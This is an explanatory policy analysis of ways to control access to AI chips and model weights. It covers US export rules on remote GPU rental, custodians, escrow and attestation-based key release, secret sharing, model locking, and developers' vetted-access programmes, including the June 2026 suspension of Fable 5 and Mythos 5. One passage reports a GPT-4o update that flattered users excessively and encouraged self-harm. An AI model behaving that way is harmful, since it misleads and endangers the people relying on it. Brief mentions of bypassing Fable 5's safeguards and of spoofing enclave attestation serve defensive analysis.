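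Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the United Arab Emirates now faces a licence requirement too, with an exception for preapproved companies. The rule's summary lists only the other five. They may differ because the rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several existing country groups, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

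The US government also intends to pressure other governments. BIS says that if a country tolerates evasion, the Commerce Department may consider import restrictions, tighter controls on chips, or export bans on the companies involved. Foreign regulators would then have a reason to check data centres that American officials cannot visit.

A company that can neither buy nor rent advanced chips might design its own and pay a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms, to produce them. BIS addressed this in January 2025 with its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which requires foundries and the companies that package chips to presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips. They could overcome the presumption through a BIS-approved designer, a BIS-approved packaging company, or an "authorised"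 designer that met set criteria. Designers and packaging companies must apply to BIS to be listed as approved (BIS, 2026).

The new rule removes two ways of overcoming the presumption for designers from the five added countries and from several groups of restricted countries. Foundries and packaging companies also need a licence to send restricted chips anywhere in the world if the designer is neither approved nor authorised. Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for some Israeli designers, because companies headquartered in Israel cannot qualify as authorised and must already have BIS's approval. The list of approved designers works much like a licence to trade, and it applies to the company itself before there is any chip to track.

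BIS tightened the controls on chips but also removed the Diffusion Rule's general licence requirement for exporting closed model weights. A June 2026 order dealt separately with Anthropic's models. A Chinese company that obtained the weights of a closed American model would still need chips to run it. The new rule may limit how many chips the company can rent, but it would not stop the company from using chips it already owned.

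### A control based on nationality

Supporters describe the rule as a matter of national security. John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, says in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the rule will keep chips from people with bad intentions and help protect America's lead in AI.

The rule is much too narrow for someone who worries about dangerous AI from any developer. An American company can train a model on 100,000 chips in the United States without a licence, and BIS does not ask whether it has tested the model. Because the rule concerns foreign data centres, it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. The Commerce Department proposed customer checks in 2024 that would have applied to such a rental, but it never put them into force.

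Licensing can also allow more trade than it blocks. In a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, BIS set conditions for selling some advanced chips to China. A supplier may ship to China and Macau no more than half the quantity of a product that it ships to customers for use in the United States, and supplying China must not divert foundry capacity from American buyers. The Chinese recipient must run rigorous customer checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. BIS would find these checks hard to inspect because it relies on a company inside the restricted country to carry them out.

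### Whether BIS can regulate a computing service

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows BIS to control exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, re-export or transfer. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether BIS has legal authority for every part of its new rule.

BIS maintains that it still regulates the chip. The operator has changed the use of an American chip from a permitted one to a prohibited one, and BIS counts that change as an in-country transfer. The 2018 Act partly supports this reading, because it defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country.

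The difficulty is that the customer never holds the chip, and the operator sells computing services both before and after the Chinese customer arrives. If taking on a new customer changes the chip's end use, BIS could require licences for much of the foreign cloud computing that runs on American chips, which Congress may not have intended in 2018. WilmerHale also notes that the rule requires existing data centres to obtain licences without identifying which prohibition those licences would lift.

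Since October 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. BIS now says the requirement always applied where a Chinese company bought the chips, was the data centre's only remote user or took more than half of its computing power, and it asks companies that broke the rule to report themselves. A National Law Review article ridicules this reading as a ban that nobody could see at the time, since the 2023 rule did not expressly mention rentals.

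BIS's support for the Remote Access Security Act also casts doubt on the claim. The bill would give BIS power over remote access to chips through cloud services, and would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had that power. The agency's announcement says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale takes as a sign of disagreement within the government. BIS still has to process the licences and defend the rule.

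The Remote Access Security Act has had some support from both parties but had not become law when the rule came out. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Enacting it would settle most of the dispute about BIS's authority over future rentals, but not about what companies were allowed to do before November 2026.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, and would require exporters to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. It does not appear to have become law. A location check might reveal that chips sold to Malaysia had ended up in China, but it would not detect a Chinese company renting chips that had stayed in Malaysia.

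### Tracking chips by treaty

Export licences depend on one government's view of who is dangerous, and China has no reason to help enforce a rule aimed at its own companies. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that would place chips in monitored facilities, would instead have the United States and China lead a coalition. Its members would limit the size of training runs everywhere, including in their own countries. Because they would not trust one another, they would verify the limits by tracking AI chips and checking how their owners used them.

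A record of where the chips are would help a country detect a hidden data centre, because chips would be missing from their recorded locations. Since the record would not show what a declared data centre was doing, inspectors would also need to confirm, for example, that the owner was running existing models and not training a larger one.

The treaty would need much finer monitoring than the November rule because it would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, which 758 H100s could reach in about 38 days. Even a cluster below the US limit could therefore break the treaty, so the draft would move small clusters into shared, monitored sites.

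According to the draft itself, governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement, and advances in AI development could make it less effective. Its members would also have to agree on who checks compliance. A company that needed an American licence to stay in business could report to BIS, but China would have little reason to accept BIS's word.

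## The case for placing chips and model weights with a separate custodian

Compute providers earn money from the developers they would have to cut off, and export licences leave the decision with one government. A separate custodian would hold something a buyer or developer needs to proceed, such as a decryption key, a password or legal title to the chips, and would hand it over only after they met agreed conditions. The custodian would not develop models, sell chips or rent out computing power.

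Custody also keeps the chips locked or the weights encrypted until the custodian acts. A compute provider, by contrast, has to notice a problem before it cuts a customer off, and the customer's work continues until then. The drawback of custody is that a slow or careless custodian also stops the work of honest customers.

A custodian can secure chips by locking them in a warehouse, since each chip can only be in one place. But anyone who has held a set of model weights may have kept a copy, so a custodian of weights would usually guard the key to an encrypted file containing them.

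### A purchase of 10,000 chips

No firm appears to sell AI chips under the arrangement described here. The arrangement is based on analogies with property escrow, securities custody and proposals for offline licensing of chips, and is only an illustration of how such a purchase might work.

Suppose a company wants to buy 10,000 H100s for a new data centre, at an assumed price of $30,000 each. It pays $300 million into an escrow account. The seller knows the money is there, but neither party can withdraw it while the custodian carries out its checks.

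The custodian checks the buyer much as a bank would, then asks who owns the building where the chips will go, who can enter it and which other companies will rent the chips. It could also ask for the site's electricity contract, since 10,000 H100s draw about 7 megawatts at full power, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. A buyer without a contract may be planning to send the chips elsewhere.

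If the custodian approves, the seller ships the chips directly to the data centre. An inspector compares the serial numbers with the order. Each chip also signs a random number with a private key that the manufacturer built into it, which shows that the serial number belongs to the chip itself. The escrow agent then pays the seller. It might hold a further deposit from the buyer, say $30 million, as security against a later breach.

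The custodian could hold legal title to the chips or the credentials needed to use them. Holding title would help if the buyer went bankrupt or tried to sell the chips, because the buyer would not own them. It would not stop the buyer from running chips in its own building, but withholding credentials could, if the chips were designed to require them. Under offline licensing, for example, a buyer could own its chips outright and still need a new key from the custodian every month.

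Most chips cannot yet do this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper that argues against restricting access to open models, says that most hardware lacks full built-in governance functions. With today's chips, the custodian would more likely hold the administrator passwords for the software that manages the cluster. The buyer's staff could bypass this arrangement by reinstalling the software.

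The custodian would release credentials in stages. If each credential lasts 30 days and each chip delivers 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, as in the earlier example of a training run, the schedule might look like this:

| Stage | Chips in use | What the custodian needs first | Most the buyer could compute in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 1,000 | Confirmed serial numbers for the whole order | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
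| Early operation | 4,000 | Successful location checks and a list of the site's customers | 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Full operation | 10,000 | An outside auditor's inspection of the site | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

The last column shows how much computation a dishonest buyer could do before its credentials expired. A buyer that broke the agreement on the first day of full operation could still perform about 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the earlier example. Weekly credentials would reduce this to about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, but the data centre would then stop whenever the custodian was unavailable for more than a week.

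To check a chip's location, the custodian could send it a random number from a server in a known place and time the reply, which the chip signs with its private key. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so if the signal takes four thousandths of a second to go there and back, the reply must come from within 600 kilometres of the server. A slow reply is weaker evidence, since a congested network also causes delays. The check would fail if the buyer extracted the private key and put it on a computer near the server.

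The unsolved problems listed in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) include verifying where chips are, making hardware tamper-resistant and enforcing limits on how people use chips. The paper warns that monitoring built into chips could let someone spy on legitimate users.

If the buyer moves the chips, rents them to a barred customer or refuses an inspection, the custodian stops issuing credentials, and the cluster shuts down within 30 days. The custodian could also keep the deposit and, if it holds title, sell the chips to an approved buyer.

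If each chip rents for $2 an hour, mistakenly shutting down 10,000 chips would cost their owner $480,000 a day in lost income. Buyers would probably demand fast appeals and compensation for errors. A custodian that faced large claims might then become reluctant to shut anyone down.

### What lenders can already seize

Lenders already have some rights over AI chips. In 2023, the compute provider CoreWeave arranged to borrow $2.3 billion against its Nvidia chips from lenders led by the investment firms Magnetar Capital and Blackstone. In a loan like this, the borrower keeps the chips and repays the loan by renting them out. The lender holds a security interest, a legal claim on the chips that it can enforce if the borrower defaults.

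US states have adopted similar rules on such claims in Article 9 of the Uniform Commercial Code. After a default, a lender may take the equipment, and needs no court order if it can do so without a breach of the peace. It may also disable the equipment in place and sell it from the borrower's premises. This would suit a data centre full of chips, which is hard to move, although the lender would still need to get in.

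The custodian in the example would have more power than a lender, because it could refuse access before the buyer had done anything wrong. A lender has to wait for a default, which usually means a missed payment or a broken loan condition. The lender has little reason to care what the chips compute as long as the borrower pays, and after a default it wants the best price for them.

A government could still build on chip loans by requiring lenders to treat certain uses of the chips as a default on the loan, and to sell seized chips only to buyers who had passed customer checks. This would be cheaper than creating a new kind of custodian, but it would not cover companies that buy chips with their own money.

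Custody could also make lending harder. Locked chips would be poor collateral unless the custodian agreed to unlock them for the next owner after a lender seized them. Lenders would probably ask the custodian to promise this in advance, and it could do so only for buyers it approved.

### Ordinary escrow of model weights

The simplest way to place weights with a third party is ordinary software escrow, such as Codekeeper's service for business customers. The supplier keeps its own copy and works as before. The escrow agent can withhold the weights from the customer until the supplier fails or another agreed event occurs, but it has no power over the supplier. Once the agent releases the weights, the customer has the complete file and can copy or alter it.

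An escrow contract could serve safety if its conditions were different. For example, a developer could deposit a new model and agree that the agent would publish the weights only after an outside laboratory had tested them. But the developer could publish its own copy at any time. That would break the contract, but nobody could undo the publication. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. The company withdrew an update of its closed model GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

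Escrow also creates another complete copy of the weights that thieves could steal. Encryption reduces this risk, and RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends it for weights in storage and in transit. If one firm stores the encrypted file and another holds the key, a thief must steal from both. The custodian's main job is then to protect a key of perhaps 32 bytes and to decide who receives it.

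### Releasing the key to approved software

Chips normally cannot compute with encrypted weights, so the custodian has to release the key before the model can run. Attestation gives the custodian some control over where the key goes. The custodian sends it to a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which the hardware isolates from other software on the same machine. The processor signs a statement of what is running in the enclave, and the custodian can check this statement remotely before sending the key.

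NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* divides the work between two parties. The model provider prepares and signs the software, encrypts the model and sets the conditions for releasing the key. The platform operator configures and starts the machines. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* adds that the system must withhold the key if any of the evidence does not match.

In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open standard that gives a custodian a formal role in this process. Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, explains it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes the same procedure and what the public tests leave out.

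Suppose a developer agrees that a hospital may run a confidential model on the hospital's own servers. Under WCM, the release would work as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and prepares a manifest, a file that identifies them. The manifest lists the hardware evidence required and the approved "measurements", which are cryptographic fingerprints of the software that may run the model. The developer and the custodian both sign the manifest.
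2. The hospital starts the approved software in an enclave and asks the custodian's key broker, the service that releases keys, for the model key.
3. The broker sends a challenge that works only once.
4. The hardware signs evidence that combines the challenge, the measurement of the running software and a temporary public key for this session. If the manifest requires it, the graphics chip supplies evidence as well.
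5. The broker checks the signatures and certificates, looks for revoked certificates and compares the measurement with the approved list.
6. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model key with the temporary public key and sends it to the enclave. If anything does not match, it sends nothing.
7. The software must renew its permission at set intervals. If the permission lapses, the software must stop serving the model and wipe the key.

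The one-time challenge prevents the hospital from reusing old evidence. The temporary public key prevents someone from forwarding evidence from an approved machine and then reading the model key on a different one. The underlying idea dates back to at least 2018, when, according to *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), a paper on running customised models privately in the cloud, Knauth and others found a way to tie a secure internet connection to an attested environment.

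Siddique demonstrated the check with a small program. The broker released a key when the software's measurement was on the approved list, and refused when he substituted a different measurement. The demonstration used a placeholder key and synthetic hardware evidence, and it did not involve a model. OPAQUE's public test suite covers 91 cases, but they also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the graphics chip. Siddique describes the results as a self-test without independent certification.

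OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, using an Nvidia H100 and separate AMD and Intel servers in commercial clouds. These are a vendor's results for its own product. The specification has not reached version 1.0.

A correct measurement shows that the expected software is running, but that software may still be unsafe. Siddique points out that a program with a function for exporting the weights still has that function after the custodian approves it. Someone therefore has to review the software before signing the manifest. A bank or trust company would probably have to hire specialists to do this, or take the developer's word that the software is safe.

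The custodian in this scheme can refuse the hospital a key or a renewal. It can also refuse to sign a new manifest, so the developer cannot add software to the approved list alone. But the developer still has the weights, and the custodian cannot stop it from running them or giving them to somebody outside the scheme. Restricting the developer as well would require keeping the weights encrypted from training onwards, as in the "model locking" proposal.

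Corvex, a US company that runs AI infrastructure, offers a similar service without a custodian (Corvex, 2026). The model builder checks the hardware itself and controls the keys, which protects it against a dishonest data-centre operator but gives nobody outside the company a veto. The two services use much the same technology, so a government that wanted independent custody would mainly have to regulate who runs the key broker.

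### What happens while the model runs

After the enclave receives the key, the weights stay in the chips' memory in readable form for as long as the model runs, which could be months for a popular model.

Corvex says its customers' weights are readable only in the protected memory of the graphics chip, and calls this protection "a certainty". But *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in that memory, says that someone with physical access could read them by probing the hardware or bypassing its firmware, even on chips that support confidential computing.

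An attacker could also target the keys that chips use to sign evidence. Help Net Security notes that a valid signature looks the same whether it comes from an authorised chip or from an attacker who has extracted the chip's key. An attacker with a stolen key could imitate an approved enclave, and the broker would then send them the model key. OPAQUE cites published research on physical attacks and does not claim to have solved the problem.

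These attacks are especially worrying when the customer owns the building, as the hospital does. For a very dangerous model, the custodian could require that the machines be in a site it inspects, so that guarding the chips also protects the weights.

*Amulet* (2025) describes another defence, intended for users' own devices. The enclave decrypts the weights and scrambles them before passing them to a graphics chip outside the enclave. The chip can do most of the calculations without receiving the original weights. This limits what an attacker can learn from the chip, but a user permitted to run the model can still query it.

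The custodian would learn little about those questions. NVIDIA requires the system to record key releases but not prompts or responses, because customers also have confidential information. A hospital employee could therefore ask for help with a cyberattack without the custodian knowing. However, the custodian could refuse to approve software that lacks a filter for such requests. If the hospital later removed the filter, the software's measurement would change, and the next request for the key would fail.

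### Dividing the key among several holders

A single custodian could lose the key, abuse it or give in to pressure from a government. Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, can divide a key among five holders so that any three can reconstruct it but any two learn nothing about it.

Suppose the key is 7. The developer chooses a random curve that has the value 7 at x = 0, such as:

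f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x²

It gives the five holders the values of the curve at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. It then deletes the key and the formula. A curve of this type has three unknown numbers, so any three holders can work out the formula and recover the key. The first three, for instance, can calculate:

3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 34 = 7

Two holders have too little information to find the key, because a curve through their two points could start at any value. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so two holders cannot rule out any possible key.

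The holders might be the developer, a trust company, an American regulator, a Chinese regulator and an international body. No single holder could release the weights, and the key could still be recovered if two shares were lost. Blocking a release would take three refusals, so the two regulators could not block one alone. If each government wanted a veto, the scheme would have to require both regulators' shares.

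Dividing a key takes almost no computation because the key is short. The vendor private.me says its product divides the weight file itself among several storage sites, so that a thief who breaks into one cannot rebuild the model. Delay is a bigger problem than computation, because a hospital that has to restart its servers at night cannot wait for regulators in three time zones. The holders would probably have to automate their approval for routine requests.

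Secret sharing protects the key only until the holders combine their shares. Whoever reconstructs the key can keep it and decrypt the weights again without asking the holders. The holders could send their shares directly to an attested enclave, but an attacker who broke into the enclave would obtain the whole key.

### Dividing the model or the computation

A custodian could also keep part of the model. If the custodian ran the last few layers of the network on its own machines, the customer would never receive the full set of weights and would need the custodian's cooperation for every answer. The custodian could stop running those layers at any time.

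Splitting a model's layers between the customer and the custodian would make it slow. Language models produce text in small pieces, and each piece would require a round trip between the two. If a round trip took 20 milliseconds, an answer of 1,000 pieces would take 20 seconds longer. The intermediate values the customer sent could also reveal something about its questions, and a customer with enough data and chips might eventually train a replacement for the custodian's layers. Reuel and colleagues list shared control of models as an open problem.

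*Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes withholding a much smaller part. Its method finds a small set of weights that the model depends on heavily and sets them to zero. The removed weights and their positions serve as the key, and the rest of the file is nearly useless without them. In a test with 100 image categories, a locked model was right 1.02% of the time, about as often as random guessing. An authorised user can restore the missing weights in one step.

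The method also allows updates. Fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) can accidentally undo other locks of this type, and under the same conditions models with older locks still scored 76–93% without a key. Wang and colleagues confine all later training to the weights in the key, so the rest of the file doesn't change.

The method was tested on models such as ResNet-152 and BERT, which are far smaller than frontier models, and on the assumption that an attacker had only limited suitable data. A rival AI company would have more. The method also leaves the authorised user with a complete working model, so a custodian would still need an enclave to keep the restored weights from leaking.

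*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning as a Service* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to lock a model by changing the scale of some of its numbers. For example, the scheme might halve the weights in one layer, so that a later layer has to double the result to give the right answer. It then splits this correction into two factors, such as 8 and 0.25, and keeps one out of the file as part of the user's key. The scheme adds little overhead and needs no special hardware, but it assumes that authorised users do not share their keys. That assumption may be reasonable for a phone app, but not for weights that a foreign intelligence service wants.

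Secure multi-party computation lets several parties run a model without ever reassembling its weights. A weight of 5 could be split into 12 for one party and −7 for another. To multiply the weight by an input of 3, the first party calculates 36 and the second −21. The results add up to the correct answer, 15, and neither party has seen the 5. Other steps, such as comparing two numbers, require the parties to exchange messages.

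Each necessary party could stop the model by disconnecting, so two rival governments could run a model jointly and neither could continue without the other. According to Song and colleagues, the drawback is that the parties must stay online and exchange a great deal of data.

Homomorphic encryption lets one computer do the whole calculation on encrypted numbers. The answer is also encrypted, so a custodian with the only key could decide whether to release each answer. The custodian would then see the answers, unless the scheme added further protection for the customer.

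Song and colleagues say that running a model under homomorphic encryption takes several orders of magnitude more computation than running it normally. If the factor were 1,000, a model that normally needs 64 chips would need 64,000 to run at the same speed. The encrypted models they cite include ResNet-20, a small image classifier. Encrypted computation is the best protection against exposure of weights in memory, but it currently takes too much computing power for large language models.

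### Binding weights to chips

A developer can also encrypt weights so that only a particular chip can use them, even if someone copies the file. *Tessera* (2026) describes a design for small devices in which the manufacturer fuses a private key into each chip. The developer encrypts the model with a random key, then encrypts that key and the identity of the approved program so that only one chip can decrypt them. The chip's enclave checks the program before using the key.

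With this design, the developer can refuse a device by not preparing a key for it. A custodian could prepare the keys instead. For a large model on 64 linked chips, it might have to prepare 64 keys and replace one whenever a chip failed. The owner of an approved chip could keep running the model indefinitely unless the program also required regular renewals.

The reverse arrangement, in which chips run only approved weights, would be much more powerful. Each chip would check for a licensing body's signature before loading a model. While the other methods protect weights that are still secret, this one could also stop people from running stolen weights or an open-weight model that later proved dangerous.

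A chip that refused to run unapproved language models would be hard to build. It receives only long lists of numbers and instructions, and from these it would have to distinguish a language model from a weather simulation that needed no approval. Changing even one weight would invalidate a model's signature, so everyone who fine-tuned a model would have to submit the new version. Older chips would still run anything. Whoever controlled the approvals could also decide which models the public was allowed to use, a far greater power than holding one developer's key.

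### Proving that a custodian still has the weights

A custodian may have to prove that it still holds a file without showing the file to anyone. For example, a customer might want to know that its escrow deposit is intact, or a regulator might require developers to preserve old models so that investigators can examine them after an accident.

The developer can prepare for such a test before it deposits the file. It chooses 1,000 random numbers, combines each one with the whole file and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any part of the input changes. At 32 bytes each, the numbers and fingerprints take up 64 kilobytes, however large the model is. Later, the developer sends the custodian one of the numbers. The custodian needs the file to calculate the right fingerprint, and the fingerprint does not reveal the weights. The developer can use each number only once,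 because the custodian could store its answer and reuse it.

For a file of several terabytes, reading everything each time would be slow. Other versions of the test divide the file into blocks and check a random sample. If the custodian has lost 1% of the blocks, a sample of 460 will include at least one missing block about 99% of the time:

1 − 0.99^460 ≈ 0.99

Passing the test shows only that the custodian had access to the file when it answered. The custodian might have fetched the file from somebody else, made other copies or, if the file is encrypted, lost the key. To test the key as well, the custodian could decrypt the model in an enclave, run it on a few agreed questions and compare the answers with those the developer recorded when it made the deposit.

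## The case for leaving access control with the developer

The developer of a closed model can already control access to it without a separate custodian. It keeps the weights, sells access to the running model, and vets customers who want to use abilities that could do serious harm, such as finding flaws in software. Supporters of this arrangement argue that giving the weights or their key to another firm would create new risks, and that the developer is best placed to notice and stop misuse.

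### Why the developer might be the safest gatekeeper

Each firm that holds a full copy of the weights gives thieves another target. If each holder had a 1% chance of losing the file in a given year, and the risks were independent, five holders would face a combined risk of about 4.9%:

1 − 0.99^5 ≈ 0.049

This objection applies more to ordinary escrow than to a custodian that holds only a key. But in either case the developer normally keeps a readable copy, so adding a custodian would not make theft from the developer less likely.

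However, developers may already have copies of their model weights in several places. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the cloud providers that offer its model Claude Fable 5, so their data centres probably hold the weights too.

A developer that runs the model can see what people ask it, which a custodian that only releases keys could not. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, has classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately sets them to let through only requests that look clearly safe, so they also block some that are probably harmless. When a classifier blocks a request, the user sees a notice and a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days, which its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*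 (2026) says helps it study attempts to get round the safeguards.

A developer that controls access to its model can change the safeguards for every user at once. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier in less than three weeks. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. If customers ran the model on their own machines, each would have to install the new version, and a custodian might have to approve it first.

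A developer can also use one set of weights to serve customers with different permissions. Claude Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model as Fable 5 but has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has vetted. An organisation that held the weights could remove all the safeguards, unless its hardware prevented this.

### Vetted access in practice

Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that organisations could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had equally capable models. The launch partners included Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. It later invited another 150, including utilities and healthcare providers, from more than 15 countries, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. If they all joined,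 the programme would have about 200 members.

Each new member has to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it gets access. Anthropic has to check who a customer is and also consider whether an honest customer can protect its account, because a thief who broke into the account could use the model as freely as the customer.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes the Cyber Verification Program, which is open to other organisations doing legitimate security work on systems they have permission to protect. At first, members got weaker safeguards only on Anthropic's less powerful models. By late November 2026, they could also apply for the newest Mythos model, and life scientists could apply through a similar programme.

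Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* calls the customers of these programmes "a set of vetted organizations" and does not give their number. Outsiders cannot judge how strict the vetting is without figures for applications and refusals.

Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. It is also preparing a system that would monitor prompts and responses automatically while storing them on the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is available, some Cyber Verification Program members with existing agreements under which Anthropic keeps no data can use Mythos 5.2 on those terms. Anthropic will therefore have less data for tracing past misuse by some of the customers subject to the fewest safeguards.

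Anthropic considers direct access the riskiest kind, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harmful work. In August 2026 it began offering some of Mythos 5's results without direct access. Customers of its Claude Security service select their own code, and the model returns a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested patches. They cannot ask the model to write an attack, but a list of flaws would still help an attacker who submitted another company's code, so Anthropic needs to know whose code it is scanning.

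Anthropic's customers can now reach this class of model in four ways:

| Route | Who can use it | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable | The public | Direct access, with classifiers that block risky requests |
| Claude Mythos | Vetted security teams and life scientists | Direct access, with fewer safeguards |
| Claude Security | Business customers on Enterprise plans | Flaws in their own code and suggested patches |
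| Partners' security products | The partners' customers | Only what the product is built to produce, such as a patch |

OpenAI's counterpart is a programme called Daybreak. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI also limited an entire model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved customers after the US government asked it to. Anthropic received an order that month rather than a request.

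### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Two days later, according to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, phoned someone in the Trump administration about a problem his company had found with the safeguards.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreigners in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply. News Anyway (2026), citing an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the order as a licence requirement, under which foreigners could use the models only with BIS approval.

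Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

National Law Review calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, told ChinaTalk that BIS had used a private "is-informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it needs a licence. The order applied to people inside the United States because giving controlled technology to a foreign national there counts as a "deemed export". McGuire said the Biden administration had generally exempted new technologies from deemed-export rules because it worried about the effect on American businesses.

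It is unclear whether the law allowed the order. The weights stayed on American servers, and foreign users received only the model's answers. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, questions whether rules written for the transfer of goods, software and technical information clearly cover this kind of access. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the order as an unprecedented extension of export law to merely using a model. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, presents the government's side, arguing that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that they exist to govern technologies with civilian and military uses, such as frontier models.

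Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models. In its own tests, several less capable models produced the same results as those in Amazon's report. This is the company's account of a flaw in its own product. However, it says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

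The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to specified organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Reddie says the letter restored access for major US companies and government agencies. On 30 June, the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

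In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company also promised officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and staff to help them run tests. Axios found it unclear what Anthropic had changed to address the department's concerns, particularly about foreign nationals.

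### Checking nationality at scale

Anthropic could not have solved the problem by blocking foreign internet addresses, because an address suggests where someone is, but the order depended on citizenship. It covered a French engineer in Boston but not an American in Paris.

The deadline made thorough checks impossible. Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If an automated system could settle all but 2% of cases among 100 million users, and a member of staff needed five minutes for each remaining case, Anthropic would have needed about 111,000 people to finish in 90 minutes:

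2,000,000 × 5 ÷ 90 ≈ 111,000

A company that checked nationality when customers signed up could spread the work over years. The shutdown therefore shows only that a developer cannot add these checks overnight, not that they are impossible. To make them routine, Anthropic would have to ask a very large number of ordinary users for identity documents and then protect those records.

Business customers pose a further difficulty because many connect their own software to a model, and the developer may never deal with the people who use it. National Law Review warned companies that the order could apply to foreign employees and contractors whose requests reached Fable 5 through an internal tool or through software that picked a model automatically. To comply without a complete shutdown, Anthropic would have needed its customers to check their own staff and users. Foreign data centres face a similar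 problem under the November export rule for chips.

The letter of 26 June avoided the problem by approving organisations instead of individuals. Anthropic could check a customer against a list without establishing each employee's nationality. This works for a model with a limited number of vetted users. It would be much harder for a public chatbot, and the government did not publicly set up any such list for Fable 5 before allowing it back.

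A separate custodian would not have handled an order like this any better. If it dealt with organisations and released keys to their machines, it would have known even less than Anthropic about the individuals asking the questions.

### Who controls access

Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide within hours, which supports part of the case for leaving access control with the developer. If customers had held the weights under 30-day keys, some could have kept using the models until July.

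However, Anthropic used this power because the government told it to, and although it controlled the servers, it could serve foreign customers again only when BIS agreed. A licensed custodian would probably be subject to similar orders, so moving the weights to one would not by itself protect users from a sudden government decision.

American customers also lost access for more than two weeks, although the order did not target them. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, says users will now see a risk that the government could cut off future models from OpenAI and Google too. That risk gives businesses a reason to keep several suppliers. It could also make open-weight models more attractive, because nobody can switch off a copy that a company runs on its own chips.

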